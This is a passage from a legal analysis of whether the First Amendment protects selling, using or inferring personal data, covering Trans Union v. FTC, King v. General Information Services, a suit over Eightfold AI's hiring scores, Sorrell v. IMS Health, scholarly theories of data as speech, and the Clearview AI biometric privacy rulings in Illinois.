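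Broad privacy statutes raise this issue because one rule can cover very different speakers. A state law that forbade anyone to infer a person's medical condition without consent would apply both to a broker that sells insurers a list of probable diabetics and to a reporter who studies public footage of a president and concludes that the president is hiding an illness. The law would almost certainly fail as applied to the reporter, whose conclusion is on a matter of public concern, meaning a subject of political, social or other interest to the community. The broker's list is about private people and private matters, for which courts sometimes allow more regulation. A trade association that brought a facial challenge would have to show that cases like the reporter's substantially outweigh cases like the broker's. The legislature could improve the law's odds by exempting journalists, but each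 such exemption would strengthen the argument that the law favors some speakers over others.

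## Credit data and marketing lists: Trans Union v. FTC

In 2001, the federal Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) accepted that lists about private people deserve less protection than reporting on public affairs. Trans Union, one of the three major American credit bureaus, sold marketers lists of people chosen based on their credit files. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to stop under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and Trans Union argued that the order restricted its speech. The court ruled against the company.

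### What a list of names gives away

Lenders sent Trans Union between 1.4 and 1.6 billion records a month, and its database covered 190 million adults. Each record, or "tradeline", listed an account's holder, type, opening date, credit limit and payment history. Trans Union turned tradelines into credit reports for lenders, employers and insurers. It also sold marketing lists. In *Trans Union Corporation, Petitioner v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, Judge David Tatel (2001) gave the example of a department store that buys the names and addresses of everyone in one area code who has both a mortgage and a credit card with a $10,000 limit.

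Such a list contains only names and addresses, but the store picked the criteria, so it knows something about the finances of everyone on the list. Trans Union also sold "modeled" products, for which it estimated a trait instead of reading it from the file. The FTC examined those products in the same proceeding.

### Why the FTC stopped the sales

Congress built the 1970 Act around the "consumer report". Information counts as a consumer report if it meets three conditions:

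1. It comes from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to others.
2. It bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living.
3. Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it, at least in part, to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose that the Act allows.

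An agency may supply a consumer report only to a customer who has one of the permitted purposes, such as deciding on a loan application. The D.C. Circuit held in 1996, at an earlier stage of the case, that choosing whom to send a furniture catalogue is not a permitted purpose.

The second condition excludes almost nothing, as Tatel remarked, because nearly any fact about people bears on their personal characteristics. It covers "any information", so an estimate can count as well as a figure copied from a bank's records. The dispute was therefore about whether lenders used the kind of information in the lists. The least detailed lists revealed only that a person had some credit account. In 1996 the court found that the FTC had not proved that lenders used that kind of information, and sent the case back.

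The FTC (2000) ruled that a trait meets the third condition if lenders use it in credit scoring models or in "prescreening", the selection of people for guaranteed offers of credit or insurance. At trial, a bank employee testified that card applicants needed at least one tradeline (a credit account on their report), and a statistician testified that scoring models divide a person's balance by their credit limit. The FTC found that age also met the condition, but names, addresses and Social Security numbers did not.

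That line was hard to apply consistently. Some lenders refuse applicants whose address is a post office box, yet the FTC decided that having one did not bear on a person's way of living. Tatel found this puzzling but did not pursue it because Trans Union had not properly challenged the FTC's interpretation of the Act. The decision is therefore weak authority for the FTC's broad reading of the statute. It matters mainly for its constitutional analysis, which takes up only a few paragraphs.

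### The D.C. Circuit's free speech reasoning

Trans Union argued that the sales ban restricted its speech and had to pass strict scrutiny. Tatel accepted that the lists were speech but held that they deserved "reduced constitutional protection", an idea he took from a libel case.

In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency wrongly told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let Greenmoss keep its damages award without proving that the agency knew the report was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which the First Amendment often requires in such suits. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the report concerned no public issue, served only the agency and its specific business audience, and went to subscribers who had agreed not to pass it on. He added in a footnote that the protection due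 to a credit report depends on its "content, form, and context".

Tatel described Trans Union's lists the same way, saying they interested only the company and its customers and related to no matter of public concern. He found that protecting the privacy of consumers' credit information was a substantial interest. Trans Union proposed a less restrictive rule that would let it sell the lists unless a consumer opted out, but Tatel replied that Congress had to choose the least restrictive means only under strict scrutiny. Trans Union also objected that the Act did not cover other sellers of consumer data. Tatel answered that Congress could single out credit bureaus because they had unique access to detailed, constantly updated credit histories.

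Trans Union also objected that the Act lets bureaus sell prescreened lists to lenders and insurers but forbids selling one to a department store. Tatel repeated the court's 1996 answer that a firm offer of credit is the sort of thing the Act is meant to promote, and that consumers can be taken to consent to it. Later in 2001, the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case and made explicit that it was applying intermediate scrutiny, relying on the commercial speech cases.

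### Justice Kennedy's dissent

The Supreme Court declined to hear Trans Union's appeal in 2002. Such refusals set no precedent and rarely draw a written dissent, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote one, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined. O'Connor was one of the three justices behind the reduced-protection idea in Powell's *Dun & Bradstreet* opinion, and she thought the D.C. Circuit's use of it needed review.

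Kennedy doubted that a precedent about a false and damaging statement should apply to true ones. He also noted that Powell, in the footnote Tatel had relied on, expressly denied that the precedent reduced protection for all credit reporting.

Kennedy called the ban "nonsensical" compared with the rule allowing prescreening. Prescreening can disclose a person's bill payment history, which is far more invasive than putting a name on a marketing list. Lenders made close to 1.8 billion prescreened offers in 1997, and only one or two percent of recipients responded. This is a serious criticism of the Act as a privacy law, and under strict scrutiny it might well have led the court to strike down the ban. The ban could survive the criticism under intermediate scrutiny, so the dispute over *Dun & Bradstreet* mattered greatly because it determined which level of scrutiny applied.

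Kennedy also thought the ruling could bankrupt Trans Union. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and plaintiffs in class actions claimed to represent all 190 million people in the database, so damages could have reached $190 billion. Trans Union survived. Nine years later, Kennedy wrote the majority opinion in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using doctors' prescription records for marketing.

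### Old arrest records after Sorrell

Companies soon argued that *Sorrell* had overtaken the D.C. Circuit's approach. After Shamara King applied for a job with the US Postal Service in 2010, the background-check company General Information Services (GIS) sold the Postal Service a report on her that listed ten dropped charges from a 2000 arrest. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars reporting agencies from disclosing arrests more than seven years old, except in reports for large loans, large life insurance policies, or jobs paying at least $75,000. King sued GIS, which argued that the seven-year limit violated the First Amendment, and the federal government joined the case to defend the limit. According to the FTC, the government argued in its brief that *Sorrell* "does not change" the settled standards for commercial speech.

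In *King v. General Information Services, Inc.*, Judge Petrese Tucker (2012) agreed and let King's suit go ahead. She found that the report concerned "purely private matters" because GIS compiled it for profit, businesses bought it to make business decisions, and only paying customers could see it. She read *Sorrell* as a case in which Vermont had tried to tilt a public debate against drug marketing, whereas Congress took no side in a debate when it limited the reporting of old arrest records. Applying the *Central Hudson* test, she found a reasonable fit between the limit and Congress's aim of protecting privacy while meeting the needs of business.

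Because arrest records are public, GIS could make one argument that Trans Union could not. It relied on a 1979 Supreme Court decision that generally stops states from punishing the publication of truthful information already in the public domain, and suggested that a government worried about old arrests could close its own records instead. Tucker answered that closing the records to everyone would restrict more speech. She also borrowed the idea of "practical obscurity" from a 1989 Supreme Court case, which is that records scattered across courthouses differ vastly from a computerised summary of them in one place.

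That reply matters for AI because Lermen and colleagues found that AI agents could assemble scattered clues about a person for a few dollars. Its weakness is that the 1989 case was about whether the Freedom of Information Act obliged the government to release a criminal history, not whether the government may stop a private company from passing one on. Tucker's opinion also comes from a trial court, so no other court has to follow it.

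### Is "purely private concern" too loose?

Critics attacked the category of private speech as soon as the D.C. Circuit used it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *CEI Files Amicus Curiae In The Case of Trans Union Corporation*, called the inquiry into "private speech" a throwback. Richard Samp, chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation (2002), complained that the ruling denied full protection to most of what people say every day, which often matters more to them than major public issues do. For example, a woman who warns a friend that a landlord keeps deposits is talking about a private matter, and few people would want a legislature to have more power to restrict her warning than a speech about tariffs.

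Tucker's version of the test makes the problem worse. A newspaper with a paywall also gathers information for profit and shows it only to paying customers, some of whom use it to make business decisions. If those features make speech private, trade newsletters and financial databases could also count as private. The test also requires judges to rank speech by its subject, although courts applying free speech doctrine are usually most suspicious of laws that do the same.

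Defenders can reply that profit and paying customers were never meant to be enough to reduce protection. A bond market newsletter may have a small, paying audience, but it doesn't report on a named person's mortgage. The Supreme Court also gave the category firmer support in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a case about protesters at a soldier's funeral. The majority wrote that speech on purely private matters often gets less rigorous protection, and used the report in *Dun & Bradstreet* as its example. But *Snyder* was again a suit for damages over hurtful speech, so it does not settle Kennedy's question about banning the sale of true facts. The government also had to justify the Act in both *Trans Union* and *King*, even though the speech got reduced protection.

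The government's position in *Trans Union* looks stronger if it rests on how the company got the data. Lenders hand over customers' records so that other lenders can judge credit risk, and the Act holds the bureau roughly to that purpose. No such limit applies to a neighbour who mentions someone's mortgage. This reading answers Samp's objection but narrows the precedent. If a company infers diabetes from posts on an open forum, its list of probable diabetics may be as private in content as Trans Union's lists, but the state could not make Tatel's argument about privileged access, because anyone could read the posts. *King* goes further, since the arrest records there were public, but it rests on the less secure idea of practical obscurity.

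### Scores for job applicants

The Act may now reach AI systems that rate job applicants. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold combines an applicant's résumé with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to give the applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, and that employers often discard low scorers before a person reads their applications. Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview.

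The suit treats the score as a consumer report. If that is right, an employer must give applicants a separate notice and get their permission before obtaining the score. Before rejecting an applicant because of the score, the employer must also provide a copy and a chance to dispute it. The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about applicants' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes among the personal data it uses. Labels of this kind allegedly include "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

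A hiring score easily bears on personal characteristics, so the hard issue is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The company moved to dismiss the suit in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems to analyse information that consumers provide. Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, supports that view in an opinion piece, *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). Polenberg would ask who gathered the information, who delivered the report and who controlled the system, and compares Eightfold to a seller of database software, which does not become a reporting agency by storing customers' data.

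That comparison works only if Eightfold adds nothing of its own to an applicant's file, and the plaintiffs say it adds material. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that a company could fall under the Act if it used data from public sources or other customers to score workers for employers. The Trump administration later withdrew that guidance, according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, so the plaintiffs must rely on the statute's text.

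The case has moved from state to federal court in California. On 1 October, Mills (2026) still treated the question as undecided in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. The suit may be the first to claim that an AI tool violates the Act, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. The better-known suit against Workday, another maker of hiring software, was brought under discrimination law. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California's anti-discrimination statute proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

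Even if Kistler and Bhaumik won, applicants would have difficulty disputing their scores. King's background report gave the wrong arrest date, which anyone could check against a court file. An applicant who scores 2.5 out of 5 can correct the job history behind the score, but no record shows what the score should have been.

If Eightfold loses on the statute and turns to the First Amendment, *Trans Union* and *King* would favour the applicants. A score that one company sells to one employer about one applicant closely fits Tatel's description of private speech. The duties at issue are also lighter than the ban on Trans Union's lists, because employers could still buy scores from a vendor that complied. Eightfold's best response would probably be to cite *Sorrell*.

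## Prescription records: Sorrell v. IMS Health

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law meant to stop drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed. Because the law limited what companies could do with data, General Information Services cited the case to defend its report on Shamara King, and Eightfold could cite it to defend its scores. The Court based its decision on the drug makers' freedom to market their products, and did not decide whether the firms that sold the data had any speech rights in it.

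### From the pharmacy counter to the sales visit

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit described how the trade worked in *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), a ruling on a similar New Hampshire law. The trade began when a pharmacy filled a prescription and stored the names of the patient and the doctor, the drug, the dosage and the quantity. Pharmacies kept the doctor's name partly for their own purposes, since medical insurers generally required it before paying, as Samp notes in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

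Data firms then bought the records, encrypted the patients' names, grouped the prescriptions by doctor, and added information about each doctor from the American Medical Association. IMS Health and one competitor, Verispan, together processed several billion prescriptions a year. They sold the resulting profiles to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives, known as detailers, visited doctors in their offices.

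Detailers used the profiles to decide whom to visit and what to say. The profiles could identify doctors who prescribed a competitor's drug, wrote many prescriptions for a particular condition, or were "early adopters" of new products. A former detailer testified that salespeople could also use the profiles to punish doctors who didn't stay loyal to a brand. Many doctors never learned that detailers had this information, although the average primary care doctor dealt with at least 28 detailers a week.

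Manufacturers spent about $4 billion on detailing in 2000. It was profitable only for brand-name drugs, which have higher margins than generics. State legislators concluded that the profiles were helping raise the cost of health care.

Vermont passed its law in 2007. As the Vermont General Assembly's *Confidentiality of prescription information* now reads, it imposes three restrictions:

1. Pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses may not sell, license or trade records that identify the prescriber.
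2. The same businesses may not let anyone use those records to market a prescription drug.
3. Drug manufacturers and marketers may not use information that identifies a prescriber to market a prescription drug.

A doctor can lift all three restrictions by consenting, which the state invites doctors to do when they apply for or renew a licence. The law cuts data firms off from their suppliers and best customers without naming the firms.

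The law has many exceptions. Businesses may sell or use the records for health care research, paying pharmacies, checking that prescriptions follow an insurer's list of approved drugs, and reviewing whether treatment was appropriate. Law enforcement officers may receive them. Anyone may market drugs with data that could not reasonably identify a prescriber. The General Assembly amended the law in 2012, after Vermont lost in the Supreme Court, but has never removed the restrictions from the state's code.

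### Information as beef jerky

New Hampshire's law, passed in 2006, barred the sale or use of such records for most commercial purposes. In *Ayotte*, Judge Bruce Selya upheld it as a regulation of conduct. He wrote that "information itself has become a commodity" and that the data firms were asking the court to find a speech restriction merely because they sold information "instead of, say, beef jerky".

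Selya gave two reasons for treating this information like any other product. The firms could still gather and analyse the records, publish them, and sell them to anyone who wouldn't use them for detailing, so the law restricted only one use of them. He also thought the exchanges had little social value, partly because doctors already know what they prescribe. He compared the law to the ban on price-fixing, which raises no free speech problem even though people fix prices by talking to each other. The court therefore applied rational-basis review, and the companies conceded that the law passed it. Selya added that the law would also pass the *Central Hudson* test, because the state had enough evidence that the profiles increased spending on brand-name drugs.

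In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012), Bhagwat, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, finds this unpersuasive and gives the example of selling a book that explains how to cook gumbo. Cooking is conduct, but the book remains speech however the reader uses it. Bhagwat also notes that Selya cited no case to support the comparison with beef jerky. This is a strong objection to treating a sale of information as conduct because of what the buyer will do later, but it doesn't apply to a law that regulates only the buyer's later conduct.

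In *Ayotte*, Selya refused to consider how the law affected conversations in doctors' offices, because no drug company or doctor had joined the suit and a plaintiff usually can't assert other people's free speech rights. When IMS Health and two other data firms sued Vermont, a trade group of drug manufacturers sued too this time. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit struck down Vermont's law, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle the conflict between that ruling and *Ayotte*.

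### Why Vermont lost

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion treated Vermont's law as based on both the content of speech and the identity of the speaker. The law burdened marketing but not other uses of the same facts, and it let a university researcher, but not a drug manufacturer, get a doctor's prescribing history. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, Vermont also let its own drug education programme for doctors use similar information.

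In its findings, the legislature explained that it wanted this imbalance because the market for ideas about medicines was often one-sided and drug marketers' messages were often "in conflict with the goals of the state". Kennedy concluded that Vermont was burdening a message because it disagreed with it, so the law went beyond content discrimination to viewpoint discrimination.

Vermont could fairly reply that its law left detailers free to visit any doctor who would see them and make any truthful claim. Kennedy answered by comparing the law to one that stopped trade magazines from buying or using ink. Such a law would censor no article, but it would take away something chosen speakers need to publish. On this reasoning, a company can object to losing data it needs for its marketing even if the data itself is not speech.

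Kennedy wrote that a law of this kind must face "heightened judicial scrutiny", but he did not explain how demanding that test is, because the law failed even the more lenient commercial speech test. The Court rejected both of Vermont's main justifications.

The state's first interest was doctors' privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* (2011) recounts Kennedy's objection that the law offered doctors a "contrived choice". Doctors who consented lost control of the information altogether, while those who refused kept it from drug marketers but not from what the Court called "an almost limitless audience" of others whom the state allowed to have it.

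Vermont's other interest was in lowering costs and improving public health, which it hoped to do by making sales pitches less effective so that doctors would prescribe cheaper drugs. Kennedy saw this as an attempt to change doctors' decisions by keeping truthful speech from them, and wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". The state could argue for generic drugs itself, but could not restrict drug companies' speech to make it less persuasive.

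### Why HIPAA looked different

The Court said that a law like the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which protects patients' medical records, would present "quite a different case". It added that Vermont "might have a stronger position" if its law had barred the sale or disclosure of prescription records except in narrow circumstances.

A broader privacy law can be easier to defend even though it restricts more speech, because the *Central Hudson* test requires a state to show that its restriction directly advances the interest it claims. A law that keeps records from nearly everyone does protect privacy, whereas one that lets researchers, insurers and officials obtain them does little to keep them private. A state that applies the same rule to its critics and its allies is also less likely to be taking sides.

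In its remark about HIPAA, the Court said only that a law like HIPAA would be easier to defend, not that it would escape First Amendment review. Samp, whose organisation had opposed New Hampshire's law in *Ayotte*, thinks the opinion accepts privacy as one of a few neutral reasons for restricting commercial speech based on its content. He notes that even a broad version of Vermont's law would be content-based, since it would cover a doctor's prescriptions but not, for example, the doctor's income.

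### What the Court did not decide

Vermont argued that selling prescription records is conduct. Kennedy replied that under the Court's precedents "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and that there was a "strong argument" that the records qualified. He did not rule on the point, because the burden on drug makers was enough to decide the case, though lawyers often quote his reply as if it were the holding.

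The Court therefore never decided whether Vermont had interfered with the data firms' own right to receive the records and pass on their analysis, or which test would apply if it had. Samp believes the firms' data is almost surely noncommercial speech, and so entitled to full protection, because a profile of a doctor doesn't propose a transaction. He suspects the justices avoided the question because some were reluctant to give a database the same protection as a political pamphlet. *Trans Union* had avoided that problem by holding that credit lists concern purely private matters, an approach *Sorrell* neither adopted nor rejected.

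### Justice Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, regarded the law as ordinary economic regulation with an indirect effect on speech. He argued that regulators routinely draw distinctions by content. The agency that reviews drug labels doesn't review furniture labels, and an electricity regulator supervises what companies say about electricity. In his view, if every such distinction called for heightened scrutiny, judges would take over decisions that belong to legislatures.

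Breyer compared this danger to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours on freedom-of-contract grounds. Lawyers now cite the case as the standard example of judges imposing their own economic views. Kennedy, quoting the dissent in *Lochner*, answered that the Constitution does not enact Herbert Spencer's theories but "does enact the First Amendment".

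Breyer also argued that the information in prescription records exists only because the government requires prescriptions and requires pharmacies to keep records of them. He added that the Court had never stopped a government from restricting the use of information that private firms gathered under such a mandate. He would have upheld the law under the commercial speech test too.

Samp thinks the dissent should have answered the data firms' claims, since the dissenters could not uphold the whole law without rejecting them. Bhagwat objects to the mandate argument on more practical grounds, pointing out that no law makes Netflix record what people watch or Amazon record what they buy. The argument may have worked for pharmacies, but it gives a state little help with most of the data companies now use to make inferences.

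### Selling a prediction of pregnancy

Scholars have disagreed since before *Sorrell* about how far the First Amendment protects data, and a hypothetical retailer illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the retailer trains a model on its customers' purchases, as Target did, to estimate each shopper's probability of being pregnant. It mails coupons for baby products to shoppers with high scores and sells their names to a company that makes prenatal vitamins. A state might ban the sale of the list, the use of the scores, or the scoring itself.

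The sale is the easiest part to describe as speech. Volokh (2000), in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, argues that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. On that view, the retailer is telling the vitamin company something about its customers, so a ban on the sale restricts speech. Volokh says he would not much mind a privacy exception in itself, but he worries about what else it would justify. For example, if a state may suppress speech because it concerns no public issue, another legislature could use the same reason against sexually themed speech.

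Volokh does accept laws that hold people to their promises, including implied ones. A customer can reasonably expect confidentiality from a doctor or a shop that sells medical supplies, but Volokh doubts that anyone expects it from a grocer. The retailer's model is hard to place under this distinction because it may combine purchases of vitamins and hand lotion. Volokh would also, tentatively, let a legislature declare that certain sales include a promise of confidentiality unless the seller prominently disclaims it. A state could use that rule to protect the pregnancy list without creating a new exception to free speech law, but a large chain could avoid the rule by adding a clear notice to the terms of its loyalty card.

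Bhagwat agrees with Volokh about where current doctrine leads but dislikes the result. He thinks the Court in *Sorrell* avoided the question of disclosure but hinted strongly at the answer. If the hints are right, he argues, the sale of customers' purchase histories is fully protected speech. A law that forbids selling one kind of information is content-based, so it must pass strict scrutiny, and few privacy laws would.

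Bhagwat thinks that the state surely has a compelling interest in keeping a person's health history secret, but doubts that it has one in protecting purchasing habits, which people share freely with shops. A court could put the retailer's pregnancy list in either category, because it states a fact about health that the retailer worked out entirely from purchasing habits. Even if the court chose health, the retailer could argue that a narrower law, perhaps one limiting what buyers of the list do with it, would be enough.

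Bhagwat would give factual speech full protection only when it contributes meaningfully to democratic self-government. Restrictions on other personal details would get intermediate scrutiny. The retailer could report that pregnancies in a county had fallen sharply, because aggregate figures can inform public policy, but a state could forbid it to sell the names. This is a sensible result for the list. However, the approach requires judges to decide which facts matter to democracy, and many facts people care about have little to do with government. Bhagwat concedes there will be close cases.

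### Making the prediction

Volokh and Bhagwat write mainly about communication, and neither gives a clear answer for a retailer that computes the scores and tells no one. In *Personalization, Privacy, and the First Amendment* (2000), Volokh observes that people constantly learn things about each other and that sellers with a financial incentive can record what their customers buy. But his argument does not cover laws on gathering information by means other than speech, and he calls the First Amendment rules for those laws unclear.

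Bambauer (2014), in *Is Data Speech?*, tries to supply that missing part by arguing that freedom of speech includes an implicit right to create knowledge, because speaking and listening are valuable only if people can also observe and think. On this account, data is not always speech. For example, a car that hits a barrier leaves a streak of paint from which an investigator could work out the car's speed and colour, but a city that repaints the barrier is not censoring anyone. Bambauer would require courts to apply First Amendment scrutiny when the government regulates information because that information would teach somebody something.

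A law against predicting pregnancy would clearly trigger that test, since its purpose is to stop the retailer from learning which customers are pregnant. A law that made all shops delete old sales records to save electricity would not, even if it ruined the model. The retailer wouldn't automatically win under Bambauer's approach, because the court would ask whether the harm from the prediction is likely and serious enough to outweigh the right to learn. A state could point to a teenager whose father learned of her pregnancy from the mail, but it would have to show that this was more than a rare accident.

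Bambauer's model fits the retailer's argument poorly in two ways. First, Bambauer assumes that data is accurate and treats the most important privacy disputes as disputes about true facts, whereas a pregnancy score is an estimate that will be wrong about some customers. A hypothesis can be protected speech, but the retailer would then need an argument about opinions as well as one about data. Second, the retailer's computer may print the coupons without any employee seeing a score. Bambauer regards information as special because a person can turn it into knowledge, and it is not obvious that a law interferes with anyone's learning if nobody at the company learns the result. The retailer could reply that an employee could look at the score at any time.

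### Regulating the business

In *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment* (2005), which the First Circuit cited in *Ayotte*, Richards argues that First Amendment analysis should stay out of ordinary commercial regulation. Governments regulate many businesses that depend on words and numbers, and judges have mostly left economic policy to legislatures since the 1930s. Richards sees the trade in personal data as another such business.

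After *Sorrell*, Richards argued that the decision had changed little. He called Vermont's law badly drafted and said it failed because it discriminated by viewpoint, which would have made it unconstitutional even if it had covered only unprotected speech. On this reading, a state could forbid retailers to predict pregnancy without the customer's consent, whatever they meant to do with the prediction. But the state could not forbid only infant formula makers to use the predictions while its own breastfeeding campaign used them to find expectant mothers, because that would be almost the same viewpoint discrimination as Vermont's.

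This explains why the Court treated HIPAA differently, and it fits the passages about Vermont's motives, but it fits others less well. Kennedy objected to the law's focus on certain content and speakers as well as to its viewpoint, and referred to "the rule that information is speech". A law limited to predictions about health would also single out a subject, even if it took no side. Bambauer objects that good policy can still violate the First Amendment, and that Richards has not explained how to tell a commodity made of information from a newspaper. That gap is more serious now than it was in 2005, because the Court in *Chiles* refused to treat a state's label as decisive.

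### Does Sorrell protect the act of inferring?

Only Bambauer's theory directly gives companies a right to infer. Volokh's argument and Bhagwat's reading of current law both protect the retailer when it tells someone that a customer is pregnant, but they support a right to infer only if the right to state a conclusion includes a right to reach it. Bambauer reasons similarly that if the First Amendment protects sharing a recording, it must also give some protection to making one. That step is plausible but not automatic. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio station that broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call, but the interception itself remained illegal. Richards's reading gives companies no general right to infer, though it would still protect them from a law that favored one side of a debate.

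The best support for such a right in *Sorrell* itself is the word "creation" in Kennedy's statement that the creation and dissemination of information are speech. He cited three precedents, which were about publishing the intercepted call, printing alcohol content on beer labels and sending a credit report to subscribers. All three involved passing information to someone else, and none held that a company has a right to work something out and keep it to itself.

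The comparison with ink gives the retailer a firmer but narrower argument. If a state barred it from using pregnancy scores only to choose who gets coupons, and let insurers, researchers and public agencies use them, the retailer could argue that the state had taken away an advertising tool that others could still use. It would not need to prove that the score was speech. A ban on making the prediction for any purpose would avoid that comparison, but a court would then have to answer the question about creating information that the justices left open in 2011.

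## Faceprints: Clearview AI in Illinois and Alberta

Two Illinois courts faced the question left open in *Sorrell* in lawsuits against Clearview AI, a New York company that sells facial recognition. Illinois requires consent before a company computes a faceprint, whatever the company plans to do with it. Clearview argued that computing a faceprint creates information and is therefore speech. Both courts refused to dismiss the lawsuits on that ground. In 2025 a Canadian judge agreed with Clearview that a consent rule went too far, but still upheld an order to stop collecting images of Albertans' faces.

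### How Clearview finds a face

Clearview's software copies photos of people from public websites, including social media. An AI system then measures the geometry of each face and stores the result as a faceprint. Judge David Hamilton (2026) writes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a ruling of the federal Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, that a customer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets back the other photos of that person in the database, with links to the sites they came from. The linked pages may reveal the stranger's name, friends, politics and religion.

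Lawsuits followed soon after *The New York Times* exposed Clearview's business in January 2020. Plaintiffs alleged that the company had copied more than three billion photos. Devany (2023), in *Clearview AI's First Amendment*, calls the resulting facial recognition database the largest known, and notes that the copying also broke the user agreements of sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. Early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, and the department store chain Macy's became a defendant for that reason. The plaintiffs also say that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

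Clearview's customers receive links to public web pages, much as a search engine's users do, and do not need to see the faceprint. The Illinois law therefore regulates an intermediate step. Clearview can argue that the state is interfering with a search engine for public pages, while its opponents can argue that measuring the distance between a stranger's eyes communicates nothing.

### What Illinois requires

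Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a business collects this data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get their written consent, as Business Insurance's *Court won't dismiss BIPA case against company with 3 billion images* explains. The Act also limits selling and disclosing the data. People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

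The legislature explained that it singled out this kind of data because people can replace a leaked Social Security number but not a face or a fingerprint, so a single theft can expose them to fraud for life.

Clearview first argued that BIPA did not apply to it, because the definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs and Clearview works only from photographs. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois rejected this argument in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022). She adopted the reasoning of an earlier case against Google, in which the judge held that an identifier is a set of measurements, whatever medium they come from. BIPA therefore requires a company to get consent to measure the faces in a photo, but not to copy the photo.

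### Two rulings on the free speech defence

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in 2020. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2020) lists among its fellow plaintiffs the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation and a sex workers' organisation, whose members may have strong reasons not to be found by strangers. Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson let the suit proceed on 27 August 2021. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, she held that making faceprints "involves expression and its predicates", meaning the steps people must take before they can speak, such as gathering information. EFF reports that she gave it some First Amendment protection but applied intermediate scrutiny.

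Coleman ruled in February 2022, in class actions that the federal courts had combined in Chicago. Clearview quoted Kennedy's line in *Sorrell* that creating and disseminating information is speech. The plaintiffs answered that extracting measurements from a face is unprotected conduct. Coleman thought Clearview had oversimplified the complaint, which alleged that the company collected public photos, republished them through a search engine, and also harvested biometric data that was not public. She concluded that this process combined speech with something other than speech, and applied the four-part test from O'Brien's draft card case.

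The parties did not dispute that Illinois had the power to pass the law, so Coleman went straight to the importance of the state's interest. She found that the legislature had acted to protect highly sensitive information from unauthorised collection and disclosure. Meyerson likewise accepted the state's interest in residents' privacy and security, and stressed how hard it is to provide a meaningful remedy once biometric data has been compromised.

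The state's interest must also be unrelated to suppressing expression. Coleman held that BIPA, "including its exceptions", neither restricts a viewpoint nor targets public discussion of an entire topic. The exceptions matter because Vermont lost *Sorrell* partly for treating some users of data better than others. BIPA also exempts some businesses, including contractors working for state or local government, but the exemptions do not depend on what a business has to say. Vermont's legislators had written that they wanted to counter the message of drug marketers, whereas the findings in the Illinois statute are about identity theft and irreplaceable identifiers.

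Finally, the law must restrict no more expression than necessary. Coleman found that BIPA met this requirement because it lets residents share their biometric data by consenting. Meyerson reasoned similarly that a consent rule returns control to the people whose identities are at risk. When Clearview complained that the rule would damage its business, she answered that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal everywhere.

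The reasoning about consent is weaker than it looks. A gym that scans its members' fingerprints can ask each of them to sign a consent form, but Clearview has no relationship with the people in its database and often can identify them only by using their faceprints. For such a company, a consent requirement is close to a ban. Coleman did not discuss less restrictive rules, such as letting people opt out, although the relaxed version of the O'Brien test did not require her to look for the least restrictive one.

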